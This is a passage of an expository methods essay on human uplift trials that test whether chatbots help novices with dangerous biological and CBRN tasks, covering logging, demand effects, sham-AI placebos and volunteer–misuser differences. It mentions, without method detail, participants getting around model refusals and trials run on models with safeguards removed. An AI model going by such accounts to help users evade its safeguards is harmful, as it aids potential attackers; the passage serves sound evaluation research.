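A reasonable compromise is to randomly choose a few participants from each group to think aloud, with an observer who says nothing except "keep talking", and let the rest work undisturbed. Researchers could then check whether those who thought aloud performed differently. They could also replay part of a recording to the other participants at the end of a session, as Sergiou and colleagues did with burglars.

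### Pauses, bursts and pasted text

Writing researchers use keystroke loggers to gather evidence about what writers are thinking without questioning them. A logger records every key a person presses and when, including text that she later deletes. Researchers divide the record into pauses, often defined as gaps of at least two seconds, and bursts, the stretches of typing between them. Some also end a burst when the writer goes back to revise. Writers tend to pause longer between sentences than within words, which suggests that many of the longer pauses involve planning.

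The same method could show how a volunteer composes a question for a chatbot. Here is an invented log:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–4 seconds | Types "my second sample looks wrong" |
| 4–13 seconds | No typing |
| 13–19 seconds | Deletes "looks wrong" and types "has turned cloudy, is this normal" |
| 19–22 seconds | No typing |
| 22 seconds | 140 words appear at once |
| 24 seconds | Sends the message |

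The chat log would contain only the finished message, so all of it could look like her own knowledge. The keystrokes show that she paused for nine seconds and replaced a vague description with a specific one, perhaps after looking at the sample again. She then pasted the last 140 words instead of typing them. If the browser history shows that those words came from a supplier's website, she was probably asking the chatbot to help her understand a page she had found herself. If they came from another chatbot, she may have been checking one against the other.

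Like the thresholds for rapid guessing, the two-second threshold is partly arbitrary, since a slow typist may take that long to find a key. A volunteer who stops typing for twenty minutes is probably working at the bench, so keystroke logs are most useful for the minute or so around each prompt. To explain longer gaps, researchers need to match them with video or notes from the bench.

### From a question to a comparison

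A trial can produce millions of recorded events, and anyone who starts by browsing them will find patterns. It is better to start with a question that distinguishes between two explanations. For example, did chatbot users request the wrong materials because the chatbot recommended them, or because they misapplied a correct recommendation?

Next, the researcher decides which events are relevant to the question. She might take each participant's first request for materials and the chatbot messages and web pages they had opened in the previous hour. Choosing the one-hour window in advance prevents her from searching further back whenever that hour doesn't support her theory.

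She then writes rules for coders, who record for each request whether the most recent advice was correct and whether the participant followed it. The rules should cover awkward cases, such as a chatbot offering two alternatives. Coders shouldn't know whether the participant succeeded, because knowing this would affect how generously they read an ambiguous message.

Two people should code at least some of the same requests independently. Percentage agreement can mislead, because two coders who nearly always choose "followed" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

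$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the coders agree on 85 of 100 requests, and one chooses "followed" 70 times and the other 75 times. Chance agreement is $0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.60$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} \approx 0.63$$

which is much less reassuring than 85%. The coders should discuss their disagreements, improve the rules and code a fresh sample. High agreement still wouldn't prove them right, since two people can share a mistaken idea of what "followed" means.

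The last step is to compare the share of wrong first requests in the chatbot and internet groups. This comparison keeps the benefit of random assignment, as long as the researcher also counts people who never made a request. Comparing chatbot users who followed advice with those who didn't loses that benefit, because more knowledgeable people may be better at knowing when to ignore advice. She should also count people rather than events, or a participant who made thirty requests will count as much as thirty participants who made one each.

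Testing many explanations also raises the risk of a false positive. If none of 21 explanations were true and a researcher ran an independent test of each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{21}$, or about 66%. For this reason, Becker and colleagues warn readers not to rely heavily on any single piece of their evidence. An explanation that emerges from one trial's logs needs to be tested in another trial.

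### What the records leave out

Logs can't show why a participant stops asking the chatbot questions. The participant may have learned enough, stopped trusting the chatbot, or decided to put in little effort for the rest of the session. Someone who intended misuse would also stop asking once they had learned enough, but they would have less reason to stop making an effort.

Logs also don't record what participants do away from the researchers' equipment. Hong and colleagues banned study at home, but software on a laboratory laptop can't detect a participant reading on her own phone in the evening. In an exit survey, they asked the internet group about forbidden AI use. Four people admitted to some, 65 denied it and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four didn't change any conclusions, but the survey couldn't identify anyone who lied. Forbidden study might be more common in the internet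 group, whose members could gain the most from a chatbot at home. If so, the measured uplift would be too small.

Detailed records also intrude on people's privacy. A screen recording can capture private messages and passwords, and a keystroke log can preserve sentences that a participant deleted. Researchers can switch off recording outside the study's own programs, but then they miss the off-platform use they wanted to find. In misuse trials, transcripts may also contain dangerous advice. If researchers keep them secret for that reason, outsiders can't code them again to check the conclusions.

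Finally, people may behave differently because they know they are being recorded. A volunteer may avoid a question that would help with the task because it makes her look foolish or sounds malicious. A misuser might also avoid suspicious questions, for fear that the AI company would report her, but she could open another account or run a model on her own computer. Researchers could measure part of this effect by running a screen recorder in randomly chosen sessions, telling participants when it is on, and comparing their prompts with those from the other sessions. This would isolate the effect of the screen recorder but not the effect of the chat log, which participants would know the researchers keep in every session.

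## Participants who know which group they are in

Volunteers in an uplift trial know that researchers keep their chat logs, and they know whether they have a chatbot. Researchers can't hide which group volunteers are in, as they could with a dummy pill in a drug trial. If the volunteers with chatbots do better, part of the gap may come from what the two groups expected, or from what they thought the researchers wanted to find.

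Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, raise this concern about their own trial, which found a much larger benefit from chatbots than Hong and colleagues did. The trial took place entirely on computers. Fifty-seven biology novices worked on hard questions from eight benchmarks (standard question sets for testing AI models). Some had a choice of chatbots, and the others had the internet alone.

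| | Written questions | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology | 47, with science or engineering backgrounds and Python experience |
| Benchmarks | 6 | 2 |
| Assignment | Each person alternated between chatbots and internet only | Random, with each person in one condition |
| Time limit | 1.5 to 6 hours per question | 5 to 13 hours per task |
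| Pay | $28 an hour | $50 an hour |

Accuracy was about 5% without chatbots and just over 17% with them, a little over three times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

On a test of practical virology problems, novices averaged 27.7% with chatbots and 5.1% without. Experts without chatbots averaged 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90. The exception was a long coding task, in which the internet group did slightly better (58.2% against 53.4%), though the difference wasn't significant. Everyone doing that task had received the key research paper, so the chatbots may have provided little extra help. If high expectations alone were enough to raise scores, they should have raised them on this task too.

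Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess so far and rated their confidence in it. Scores rose over time on most benchmarks for people with chatbots and hardly moved for the internet group, who had no chatbots. But participants could stop early if they felt they had made no real progress since their last guess. The flat scores could therefore mean that the internet group couldn't get any further or had stopped trying.

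On several benchmarks, participants had to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Someone guessing at random on a list of four would get the whole list right about one time in 16, or 6%. The internet group scored 5.1% on virology, so the scores alone don't show whether participants tried hard and were lost or had given up.

Participants received no bonus for correct answers, which Zhang and colleagues say gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist, which the payment experiments with students suggest can lower scores. A few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one early. They kept the other because fewer of its questions were online, and asked participants not to look at the answers. Participants in the internet group may have been more likely to look anyway,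 as with forbidden study in Hong's trial, and this would make the measured uplift too small.

### What the 89.6% counts

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Participants wrote notes after each task, and a language model marked the notes that described a struggle with refusals or safety filters, which left 89.6% unmarked. Participants were asked when a chatbot had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but they weren't asked about safeguards. Someone who met a refusal, rephrased the question and never mentioned it would count toward the 89.6%. The paper's summary overstates the result by saying that most participants "reported little difficulty", since most reported nothing about safeguards either way.

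It is also unclear what the 89.6% is a percentage of. The paper gives the total as 57 participants, but its percentages for the chatbot condition fit a total of 77 (69 out of 77 is 89.6%) and don't fit any total up to 57. Many of the questions may never have triggered a safeguard, but on the long virology task, two of the four models tested without human users refused most or all of the prompts. Counting refusals in the chat logs and checking what each person did next would show much better how well the safeguards worked.

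### What participants think the researchers want

The psychologist Martin Orne introduced the idea of demand characteristics, or cues about what the researcher expects, in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962). He had found that acquaintances he asked to do five push-ups as a favor tended to ask why, while others he asked to do them for an experiment tended to ask where.

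Orne also gave people 2,000 sheets of addition problems and told them to keep working until he returned. They were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. In a later version, people had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and they kept going for hours. Orne concluded that participants assume an experiment has a purpose, try to work out what it is, and want to be useful.

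Zhang's participants could easily guess the study's purpose. The researchers encouraged people with chatbots to use them. After each task, they asked people without chatbots which obstacles a chatbot might have helped them overcome. Someone who answers that question repeatedly for two months will learn what answer the researchers expect. One participant without a chatbot wrote that the questions "would have been way easier with an LLM". That may well be true, but asking "What would have helped?" would have revealed less about the study's purpose.

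Participants with chatbots who guess the study's purpose may work harder to please the researchers, which would make the uplift look too large. But wanting to please can only add effort, and effort alone is not enough for some tasks. On one of the three shorter coding tasks, everyone in both groups scored zero.

People without chatbots may give up because they feel they are in the worse group, which would also inflate the measured uplift. Someone who alternates between conditions may be especially tempted to do this, because she knows she will have the chatbots back for the next question. People without chatbots may instead try harder to prove that they can manage without AI, which would make the uplift look too small.

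Participants may also want AI to look dangerous or safe. Some participants in Zhang's study had evaluated language models before, including red teamers, who look for ways to make AI systems misbehave. A participant who worries about AI could try less hard when she has only the internet, while one who fears new restrictions on chatbots could ignore their best advice. Because participants alternated between conditions, one person could influence both sides of the comparison. Only ten people answered the written questions, so one or two people acting this way could noticeably change the result.

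Some evidence suggests that participants weren't generally trying to make AI look dangerous. On two benchmarks, models working alone scored 49.2% and 60.5%, while novices using chatbots scored 25.3% and 42.2%. Participants who wanted to show how much the chatbots knew could probably have done better by copying the chatbots' answers. But they had several chatbots to choose from and couldn't be sure which one was right.

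### Placebos for AI

Zhang and colleagues write that they could not hide from participants which group they were in because no placebo for a language model exists. But other researchers have made placebos for simpler kinds of AI by telling people that an AI was helping them when it wasn't.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles online. In their first experiment, they analyzed data from 255 people in three groups. They told one group that an AI system would adjust the difficulty based on their mistakes, another that it would adjust the difficulty based on their stress, read through a webcam, and the third that nothing would be adjusted. In fact, everyone got the same puzzles. People expected to do significantly better only with the system that supposedly tracked mistakes. Accuracy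 was similar in all three groups, at 71.1%, 67.6% and 70.6%. In a second experiment, 75 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam system.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues attached electrodes to people's fingers and told them that an AI system would use their stress levels to adjust the pace of a task. A letter flashed up for a twentieth of a second, and people had to say which of two letters it was. The researchers told about half of the 64 participants that the system improved performance and the rest that it made performance worse.

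von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested 28 students with an ordinary computer mouse. They told the students that AI would correct their movements in some rounds, and they even staged a small setup error to make this more believable. The table compares people's estimates of their own performance with how they actually did. For von Felten's study, it uses the version in which the AI supposedly worked through software alone.

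| Experiment | Estimate with sham AI | Estimate without | Result with sham AI | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 24.4 of 40 puzzles | 21.1 | 61.2% solved | 60.8% |
| Kloft and colleagues | 142 of 200 letters | 130 | 90.1% correct | 89.4% |
| von Felten and colleagues | 5.6 on a 7-point scale | 3.6 | 5.57 bits per second | 5.54 |

People expected a lot from an AI system that didn't exist, but their performance hardly changed. Kloft and colleagues found that people were slightly more accurate with the sham system and responded in 604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 without it. Practice made a bigger difference, with responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

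Expectations may not have caused even this small gain. Only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the system, and the gain was no larger for believers than for doubters. But the researchers asked about belief after revealing the deception, when people may not have wanted to admit they had been fooled.

Warning people that the AI would hurt their performance didn't make them expect to do worse. In an online follow-up with 90 people, Kloft and colleagues required half to show they had understood the negative description. These people no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still thought it would make them faster. Telling people to keep an open mind about a chatbot is therefore unlikely to remove their high expectations.

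The findings of no effect are less precise than they look. The figures that Kosch and colleagues give for their second experiment imply a 95% interval of about −5 to +6 percentage points for the effect of the sham system. Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more from the AI system gained more from it (a correlation of 0.28), and they take this as partial support for an effect on performance. Practice could also explain the correlation. People estimated their scores just before each round, so those who had the sham system in the second round may have expected to do better, and done better, because they had warmed up.

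For two reasons, these results may not apply to long tasks. Kloft's task took about 17 minutes and presented the next letter whether or not people felt hopeful. In a task that lasts 13 hours or eight weeks, expectations can affect whether someone tries again after a failure, which none of these experiments measured. Long tasks also give people time to find out what the AI system can do, as the chatbot users in Hong's trial seem to have done when they lost some of their faith in it. Expectations might therefore affect persistence more at the start of a long trial than at the end.

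The sham systems also worked only because they were supposed to run in the background. A chatbot has to answer questions, and a user would soon notice if it couldn't. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that a language model has no placebo in the strict sense.

### Telling people what the researchers hope for

Researchers can also estimate how much participants' guesses about a study affect its results by changing those guesses on purpose. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposes telling some participants that the researchers expect a high result and others that they expect a low one. If these messages influence people at least as strongly as the study's ordinary cues, the result without any influence should lie between the two groups' results.

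An uplift trial would need both messages in both groups. Suppose that these percentages of people complete a task:

| Message | With chatbot | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| "We expect people in your group to do better than usual" | 44% | 23% |
| No message | 40% | 20% |
| "We expect people in your group to do worse than usual" | 35% | 18% |

The ordinary estimate of uplift is 40 − 20 = 20 percentage points. For the lowest plausible value, the researcher assumes that the study's cues had been helping the chatbot group and holding back the internet group. She therefore compares chatbot users who heard the discouraging message with internet users who heard the encouraging one. For the highest value, she does the opposite:

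$$\text{lower bound} = 35 - 23 = 12 \qquad \text{upper bound} = 44 - 18 = 26$$

Demand could account for some of the 20 points, but not all. This conclusion doesn't follow if the study's ordinary cues are stronger than the messages, which is possible when participants see the researchers every day for weeks. It also doesn't follow if some people do the opposite of what they think the researchers want.

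The method needs many participants. If Hong and colleagues had divided their 153 volunteers among the four groups that hear a message, each group would have had about 38 people. The 95% interval around the lower bound in the example would then run from about −8 to +32 points. Narrowing it to 5 points on either side would take roughly 620 people per group. It would be more realistic to test the messages on a short online task and use the result as a rough guide.

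De Quidt and colleagues tried their method on 11 standard tasks, with around 19,000 participants according to their 2017 working paper, and found bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. They conclude that demand effects are probably modest in most studies. To compare this with Zhang's result, we can convert the odds ratio into standard deviations:

$$d = \ln(4.16) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi} \approx 0.79$$

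If demand had raised the chatbot group's scores by 0.13 and lowered the internet group's by the same amount, an effect of 0.53 would remain. That makes it hard to attribute the whole result to demand, but the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. In the dictator game, one of de Quidt's tasks, people decide how much money to share with someone else, so a participant can please the researchers by changing the amount. Wanting to please them isn't enough to get a virology question right, though a participant can easily get it wrong by not trying.

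Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson found even weaker effects in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019). They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers hoped to find. This didn't change the results. Paying people to answer as the researchers expected didn't reliably produce those answers either.

These findings are good evidence that participants who guess a hypothesis won't necessarily confirm it. But people who take an online survey spend a few minutes on it and never meet the researchers. Most of Zhang's participants who answered written questions were staff who worked in person over two months. These staff had more reason than survey respondents to care about the outcome, and more chances to influence it.

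### Remedies and their limits

Hong and colleagues used blinded scoring, which stops assessors from favoring one group. Zhang's multiple-choice questions needed no judgment to score, and the researchers who collected the data couldn't see most of the correct answers. Blinding is harder with written work. Zhang's chatbot users wrote about 38 more words per response and used more step-by-step lists, so an assessor could often guess who had used a chatbot. Blinded scoring also can't correct for a participant who gave up long before submitting an answer.

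Researchers can also conceal their hypothesis, for example by describing a trial as a comparison of research tools. If each person stays in one group, researchers can avoid telling the internet group that anyone else has a chatbot. This might prevent some resentment, but participants can infer the comparison from a rule against using AI. Concealment also raises an ethical problem in misuse research, because volunteers may reasonably want to know before agreeing to take part that they are helping to measure a danger.

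Before assigning anyone to a group, researchers can ask participants what result they expect and which result they would like to see. This is more useful than asking what they think the study is about, because nearly everyone in an uplift trial will have guessed. Researchers can then check whether the measured uplift is larger among people who hoped for a large one. Such a difference wouldn't prove that hope caused it, since enthusiasts may also be better at using chatbots. People who intend to skew the result may also not admit which result they want.

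Hong and colleagues trained everyone to use chatbots, which rules out the explanation that one group did better because it got more attention or a better introduction to the tasks. This training can't equalize motivation, and it may worsen the internet group's disappointment by showing them what they will be missing.

An active control gives the comparison group something that also seems helpful, such as an older chatbot. If researchers tell participants only that they will get one of several AI systems, both groups can start with similar expectations. But the trial then measures only the new chatbot's advantage over the old one, which may itself provide a lot of uplift. Participants may also work out which chatbot they have, since many of them use chatbots at home.

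A third group could help separate the effect of expectations from the effect of real assistance. One group would get an ordinary search engine, another the same search engine labelled as AI-powered, and the third a chatbot. Any difference between the two search groups would have to come from the label. This would probably work better for one of Zhang's 90-minute questions than for an eight-week trial like Hong's, because over eight weeks people would have plenty of time to notice that the "AI" finds the same pages as any other search engine.

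## Can paid volunteers stand in for people who intend harm?

Even if researchers could cancel out the effects of what participants in an uplift trial expect or hope for, the participants would still be volunteers who, as far as anyone knows, don't want to hurt anybody. Some researchers have tried to narrow the gap between volunteers and people who intend harm by asking volunteers to plan an attack as a misuser might.

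### Volunteers who plan attacks

For a study by the policy institute RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study had 15 teams and found no significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans ($p = 0.64$). With so few teams, only a very large difference would have been likely to show up. The chatbots also dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

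OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Participants answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, instead of planning a whole attack. Each question concerned a different process so that nobody could combine the answers. OpenAI told people with GPT-4 to use whatever source they found most helpful, and warned the others that using any AI would disqualify them.

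On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The experts' larger gain may not be due to their expertise, because they had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

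In a series of trials, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people using Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher and made fewer critical mistakes than people with only the internet. The trials were small, with eight to ten people per condition according to Gupta and colleagues.

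Gupta and colleagues' own trial, run at Amazon on an unreleased model, was far larger. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527, who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Except in the nuclear scenario, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant science but couldn't have a degree in it.

Each participant received a roughly one-page profile of an attacker's life, radicalization and motives. In three scenarios, the attacker was a lone "incel", part of an online subculture of men who resent being unable to find a partner, with $7,500 to spend. In the nuclear scenario, he was a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000. Participants had six hours to write a plan in the first person. Some had only a search engine, and others had the model from the start. A third group planned without the model, then spent four hours on a second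 day revising their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. They concluded that only the radiological plans met this standard, although the radiological gains they describe are in new plans. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds after Amazon retrained it and updated its filters.

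The comparison for revised plans has a serious weakness, because nobody revised a plan without the model. Four more hours and a night's sleep could have improved the plans anyway. A fourth group that spent the second day with only a search engine would have separated the effect of the model from that of the extra time.

### A motive on paper

A volunteer can learn an attacker's motive from a profile, but reading it can't give her that motive. The profile may still help her make decisions that follow from the motive, such as whether to plan an escape, but it is less likely to keep her working when she is bored.

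Gupta and colleagues partly made up for this by assigning a facilitator to every 5 to 15 participants. Facilitators checked in during the session, fixed technical problems, and confirmed at the end that each plan was complete. A misuser has to supply this discipline himself. The researchers also told the experts that a real attacker might have weeks or months, so they shouldn't mark a plan down for using short bullet points if its author could probably have added the detail. This instruction helps the comparison because chatbots tend to write at length, and OpenAI suspected that its own gains in completeness partly reflected how much people wrote down. But the instruction also makes the scores depend on what experts imagine a volunteer could have done with more time.

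OpenAI's timings suggest that volunteers stop early. Participants had five hours, but half finished within about three, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. Yet on four of the five questions, very few answers scored 9 or 10. Participants may have believed that their answers were complete, but a misuser whose project depended on an answer would have had more reason to check it. OpenAI lists the time limit as a weakness of the trial, but most participants were probably limited more by their willingness to continue.

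### When giving up early changes the result

Suppose misusers would succeed 20% of the time with a chatbot and 10% without one. Suppose also that volunteers give up sooner, which halves their success rate with and without the chatbot.

| | With chatbot | Without | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 20% | 10% | 2 | 10 points |
| Volunteers | 10% | 5% | 2 | 5 points |

The trial gives the right ratio but only half the true difference. For every 1,000 misusers, the chatbot would lead to 100 more successes, but the trial predicts 50. A company that has promised not to double anybody's chances could rely on the ratio, but a government estimating how many attacks to expect would need the true difference.

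The ratio survives here because persistence works like a separate hurdle that the same share of people clear in each group. If $s$ is that share, it cancels out:

$$\frac{s \times P(\text{success with chatbot} \mid \text{persists})}{s \times P(\text{success without} \mid \text{persists})}$$

Persistence may instead mean trying again after a failure. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in $n$ attempts is

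$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Now suppose that a chatbot raises $p$ from 5% to 10%.

| Attempts | With chatbot | Without | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2.0 | 5 points |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 1.6 | 25 points |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 1.1 | 7 points |

If volunteers try once and misusers try ten times, the trial overstates the ratio of success rates with and without the chatbot, and finds only a fifth of the true difference. With enough attempts, almost everyone succeeds and the chatbot hardly matters. The error can also go the other way if persistence mainly helps people who have a chatbot. Researchers could get a better idea of which happens by recording every attempt and reporting success per attempt. Attempts aren't independent, though, because someone who fails by misunderstanding a step will fail at it again.

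Extra time has a similar effect to extra attempts. If a chatbot mainly saves time, a short trial exaggerates uplift because the comparison group runs out of time before it can catch up. This may apply to growing cells in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner.

The same trial allows a rough check on persistence, because 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions.

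| Growing cells | With chatbot | Internet only | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 13.6 points |
| Those who attended enough sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 17.2 points |

In both groups, people who kept coming had a higher success rate. Counting only those people hardly changed the ratio between the groups' success rates but increased the difference by about a quarter, much as in the first example. This comparison is only suggestive, because removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Continuing to turn up also takes less persistence than working alone for a year.

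### Does hourly pay buy the wrong motivation?

The trial by Hong and colleagues paid participants a bonus for completing the protocol, in addition to an hourly wage. A common criticism of the trial is that people who work for an hourly wage lack the motivation of a determined attacker, so researchers should offer a substantial bonus for success. This criticism is wrong if it means that the trial paid no bonus.

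It may still be right if the bonus rewarded attendance more than success. Participants attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, but only nine people completed the three core tasks. This is what we would expect from such a bonus, though the tasks were also very hard, which could explain the low completion. Hong and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the size of the bonus and the rule for earning it.

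Reports of the other trials include even less about pay. OpenAI mentions the cost of compensating participants but gives no rates, and Gupta and colleagues don't describe payment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who compare a model with people to explain how those people were motivated. This rule was written for benchmarks, but the standard's provisional advice on uplift trials recommends a suitable hourly rate plus bonuses for reaching milestones, because many misusers would be highly motivated.

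In the standard's hypothetical example of a written test, participants earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, plus a $200 bonus for scoring above 80%. A bonus equal to one more hour's pay might persuade someone to check her answers, but it is a much weaker motive than that of a person who is willing to go to prison.

Raising bonuses to make participants more persistent also gives them a reason to cheat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people without a chatbot may use a commercial one after hours, and that participants who know each other may share what they learn. Either kind of contamination would make uplift look too small.

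Researchers interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggest an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This seems sensible as long as participants can keep their bonuses. Otherwise, the people who gained most from cheating would have the most reason to stay silent.

### Misusers choose themselves, and their methods

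Payment can make volunteers work harder, but researchers still choose who takes part, whereas misusers are self-selected. OpenAI required participants to pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. These precautions are reasonable for a study of dangerous information, but they also exclude some of the people most likely to resemble misusers.

Self-selection could make misusers either more or less successful than volunteers. Someone who decides to attempt a difficult attack may be unusually confident in her abilities, perhaps with good reason, but she may also be isolated or have poor judgment. Self-selection's effect on uplift is somewhat easier to predict, because people who turn to a chatbot for help probably expect to be good at using one. The misusers who matter most for an AI company's decisions may therefore gain more from the chatbot than the average volunteer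 would.

Misusers can also choose their method, which affects success more clearly. Gupta and colleagues compared the experts' scores with real plots by people outside governments. The table gives estimates for plans written or revised with the model, from whichever of two expert panels was less confident on average.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real plots with an apparent intent to use a weapon | 387 | 89 | 42 |
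| Attackers used the weapon | 55% | 26% | 7% |
| Experts' estimate for volunteers' plans | 11% | 7% | 23% |
| At least 100 casualties | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Experts' estimate for volunteers' plans | 11% | 2.6% | 21% |

Real chemical plotters used their weapon five times as often as the experts expected the volunteers to, but they rarely harmed as many as 100 people. Most likely, many of them attempted attacks they were capable of carrying out, while Gupta and colleagues gave every volunteer in a scenario the same weapon and an ambitious goal. The database probably also misses plots that ended before anyone noticed them, which would make the 55% rate of weapon use too high.

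None of the 42 real plots caused 100 casualties. If each had a 7% chance of doing so, there would be only about a 5% probability of seeing none, so the radiological estimate of 21% looks much too high. The model may have improved the plans, but the experts were also judging documents, and a real plotter can lose his nerve or run out of money while carrying out a plan that looks sound on paper.

Uplift also depends on which pathway a person takes. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a trial has to restrict participants to a particular pathway, and that finding no uplift there doesn't rule it out elsewhere. A misuser can pick the pathway where a chatbot helps most, so an assigned task may underestimate uplift even if the volunteers behave exactly as misusers would.

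### How much should volunteers know?

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with degrees in the relevant science partly because they thought experts' existing skills would inflate the measured effect. That argument is weak for a trial with a comparison group, since experts would raise success in both groups. If they could already do most of the task, they would usually shrink the ratio between the groups' success rates. A better reason to exclude them is that many companies ask in their safety policies whether a model gives dangerous abilities to people who lack them.

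History gives some reason to study experts as well as students with one college course. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, had money, several years to prepare, and members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a government biodefense researcher sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

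Expertise raises success in both groups, though its effect on uplift is uncertain. Experts have less to learn from a chatbot, but they can ask more precise questions and recognize wrong answers. OpenAI's results can't show which matters more because its experts and students used different versions of GPT-4. Repeating the trial with the same version for both cohorts would have been more informative than recruiting more people.

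Aum was also a group, whereas OpenAI tested individuals, partly because lone attackers are hard to identify. OpenAI acknowledges that some past attackers worked together. A member of a group can ask a colleague, so a chatbot may help her less than it helps someone working alone. But Aum's biological program isn't known to have killed anyone, despite the group's resources and determination. One case can't establish a rule, but it is a reason not to assume that a motivated person would succeed wherever a paid volunteer fails.

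### Working in secret

Most of the differences so far make volunteers look less capable than misusers, but differences in working conditions have the opposite effect. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to obtain materials or set up the space. Trials that end with a written plan leave out even more, since nobody has to carry it out. Anthropic says its planning trials leave out both access to materials and persistence.

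If a misuser has the same chance of getting what she needs with or without a chatbot, this extra step lowers both success rates by the same proportion. Their ratio stays the same and the difference between them shrinks, as with persistence in the first example. If a chatbot also helped at that step, a trial that left out the step would underestimate the ratio. Having to hide the work affects success in the same way, because a person working in secret has worse equipment and more interruptions.

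Fear of detection is harder to assess because it changes whom a misuser can ask for help. Unlike a stuck student, she may not go to a professor because she worries that the professor will call the police. This could make a chatbot more valuable to her, but she may also use it less if she worries that the company reads her messages. Hong and colleagues blocked email and forum posts, which resembles the situation of someone too frightened to ask people for help. A bolder misuser might ask people and invent an innocent reason for her questions. A fairer comparison for her would let both groups contact people and give only one group a chatbot.

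These obstacles also make success rare. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio's denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that a system has given people a new ability and needs the closest scrutiny.

That makes sense if the true success rate without AI is zero, but a small trial can produce a zero by luck. Suppose that a chatbot makes no difference and that 2% of people succeed either way. With 50 people in each group, the probability that nobody succeeds without the chatbot and at least one person succeeds with it is

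$$0.98^{50} \times (1 - 0.98^{50}) \approx 0.36 \times 0.64 \approx 0.23$$

Almost a quarter of such trials would produce a false alarm about a useless chatbot. Researchers should therefore report an interval for each success rate and perhaps also measure partial progress.

### Reluctance and refusals

Volunteers who feel uneasy about planning an attack may hold back, which lowers success in both groups. OpenAI's participants were first trained on how research can be misused, and were warned that the information they produced could help an attacker. Responsible researchers can hardly omit such training, but it may have made some participants less thorough. A chatbot could also reduce the unease, because copying an unpleasant paragraph is easier than composing one. In that case, uplift would be larger among reluctant volunteers than among misusers, who don't need help overcoming unease.

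Harmless laboratory tasks like those in Hong's trial avoid most of this problem because they test competence, not willingness to harm. But they can't show how someone who intends harm would choose a target or decide to give up.

Unlike everything above, a chatbot's safeguards affect only the group with the chatbot. Suppose again that 10% of people succeed without a chatbot and 20% with an unrestricted one. If safeguards prevent half of the additional successes, the rate with the chatbot falls to 15% and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. Anthropic removed the safeguards in its planning trials, and Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. Their results therefore describe what a misuser could do if she got past these protections or found an equally capable model without them. They are likely to overstate uplift for an ordinary user of a protected chatbot.

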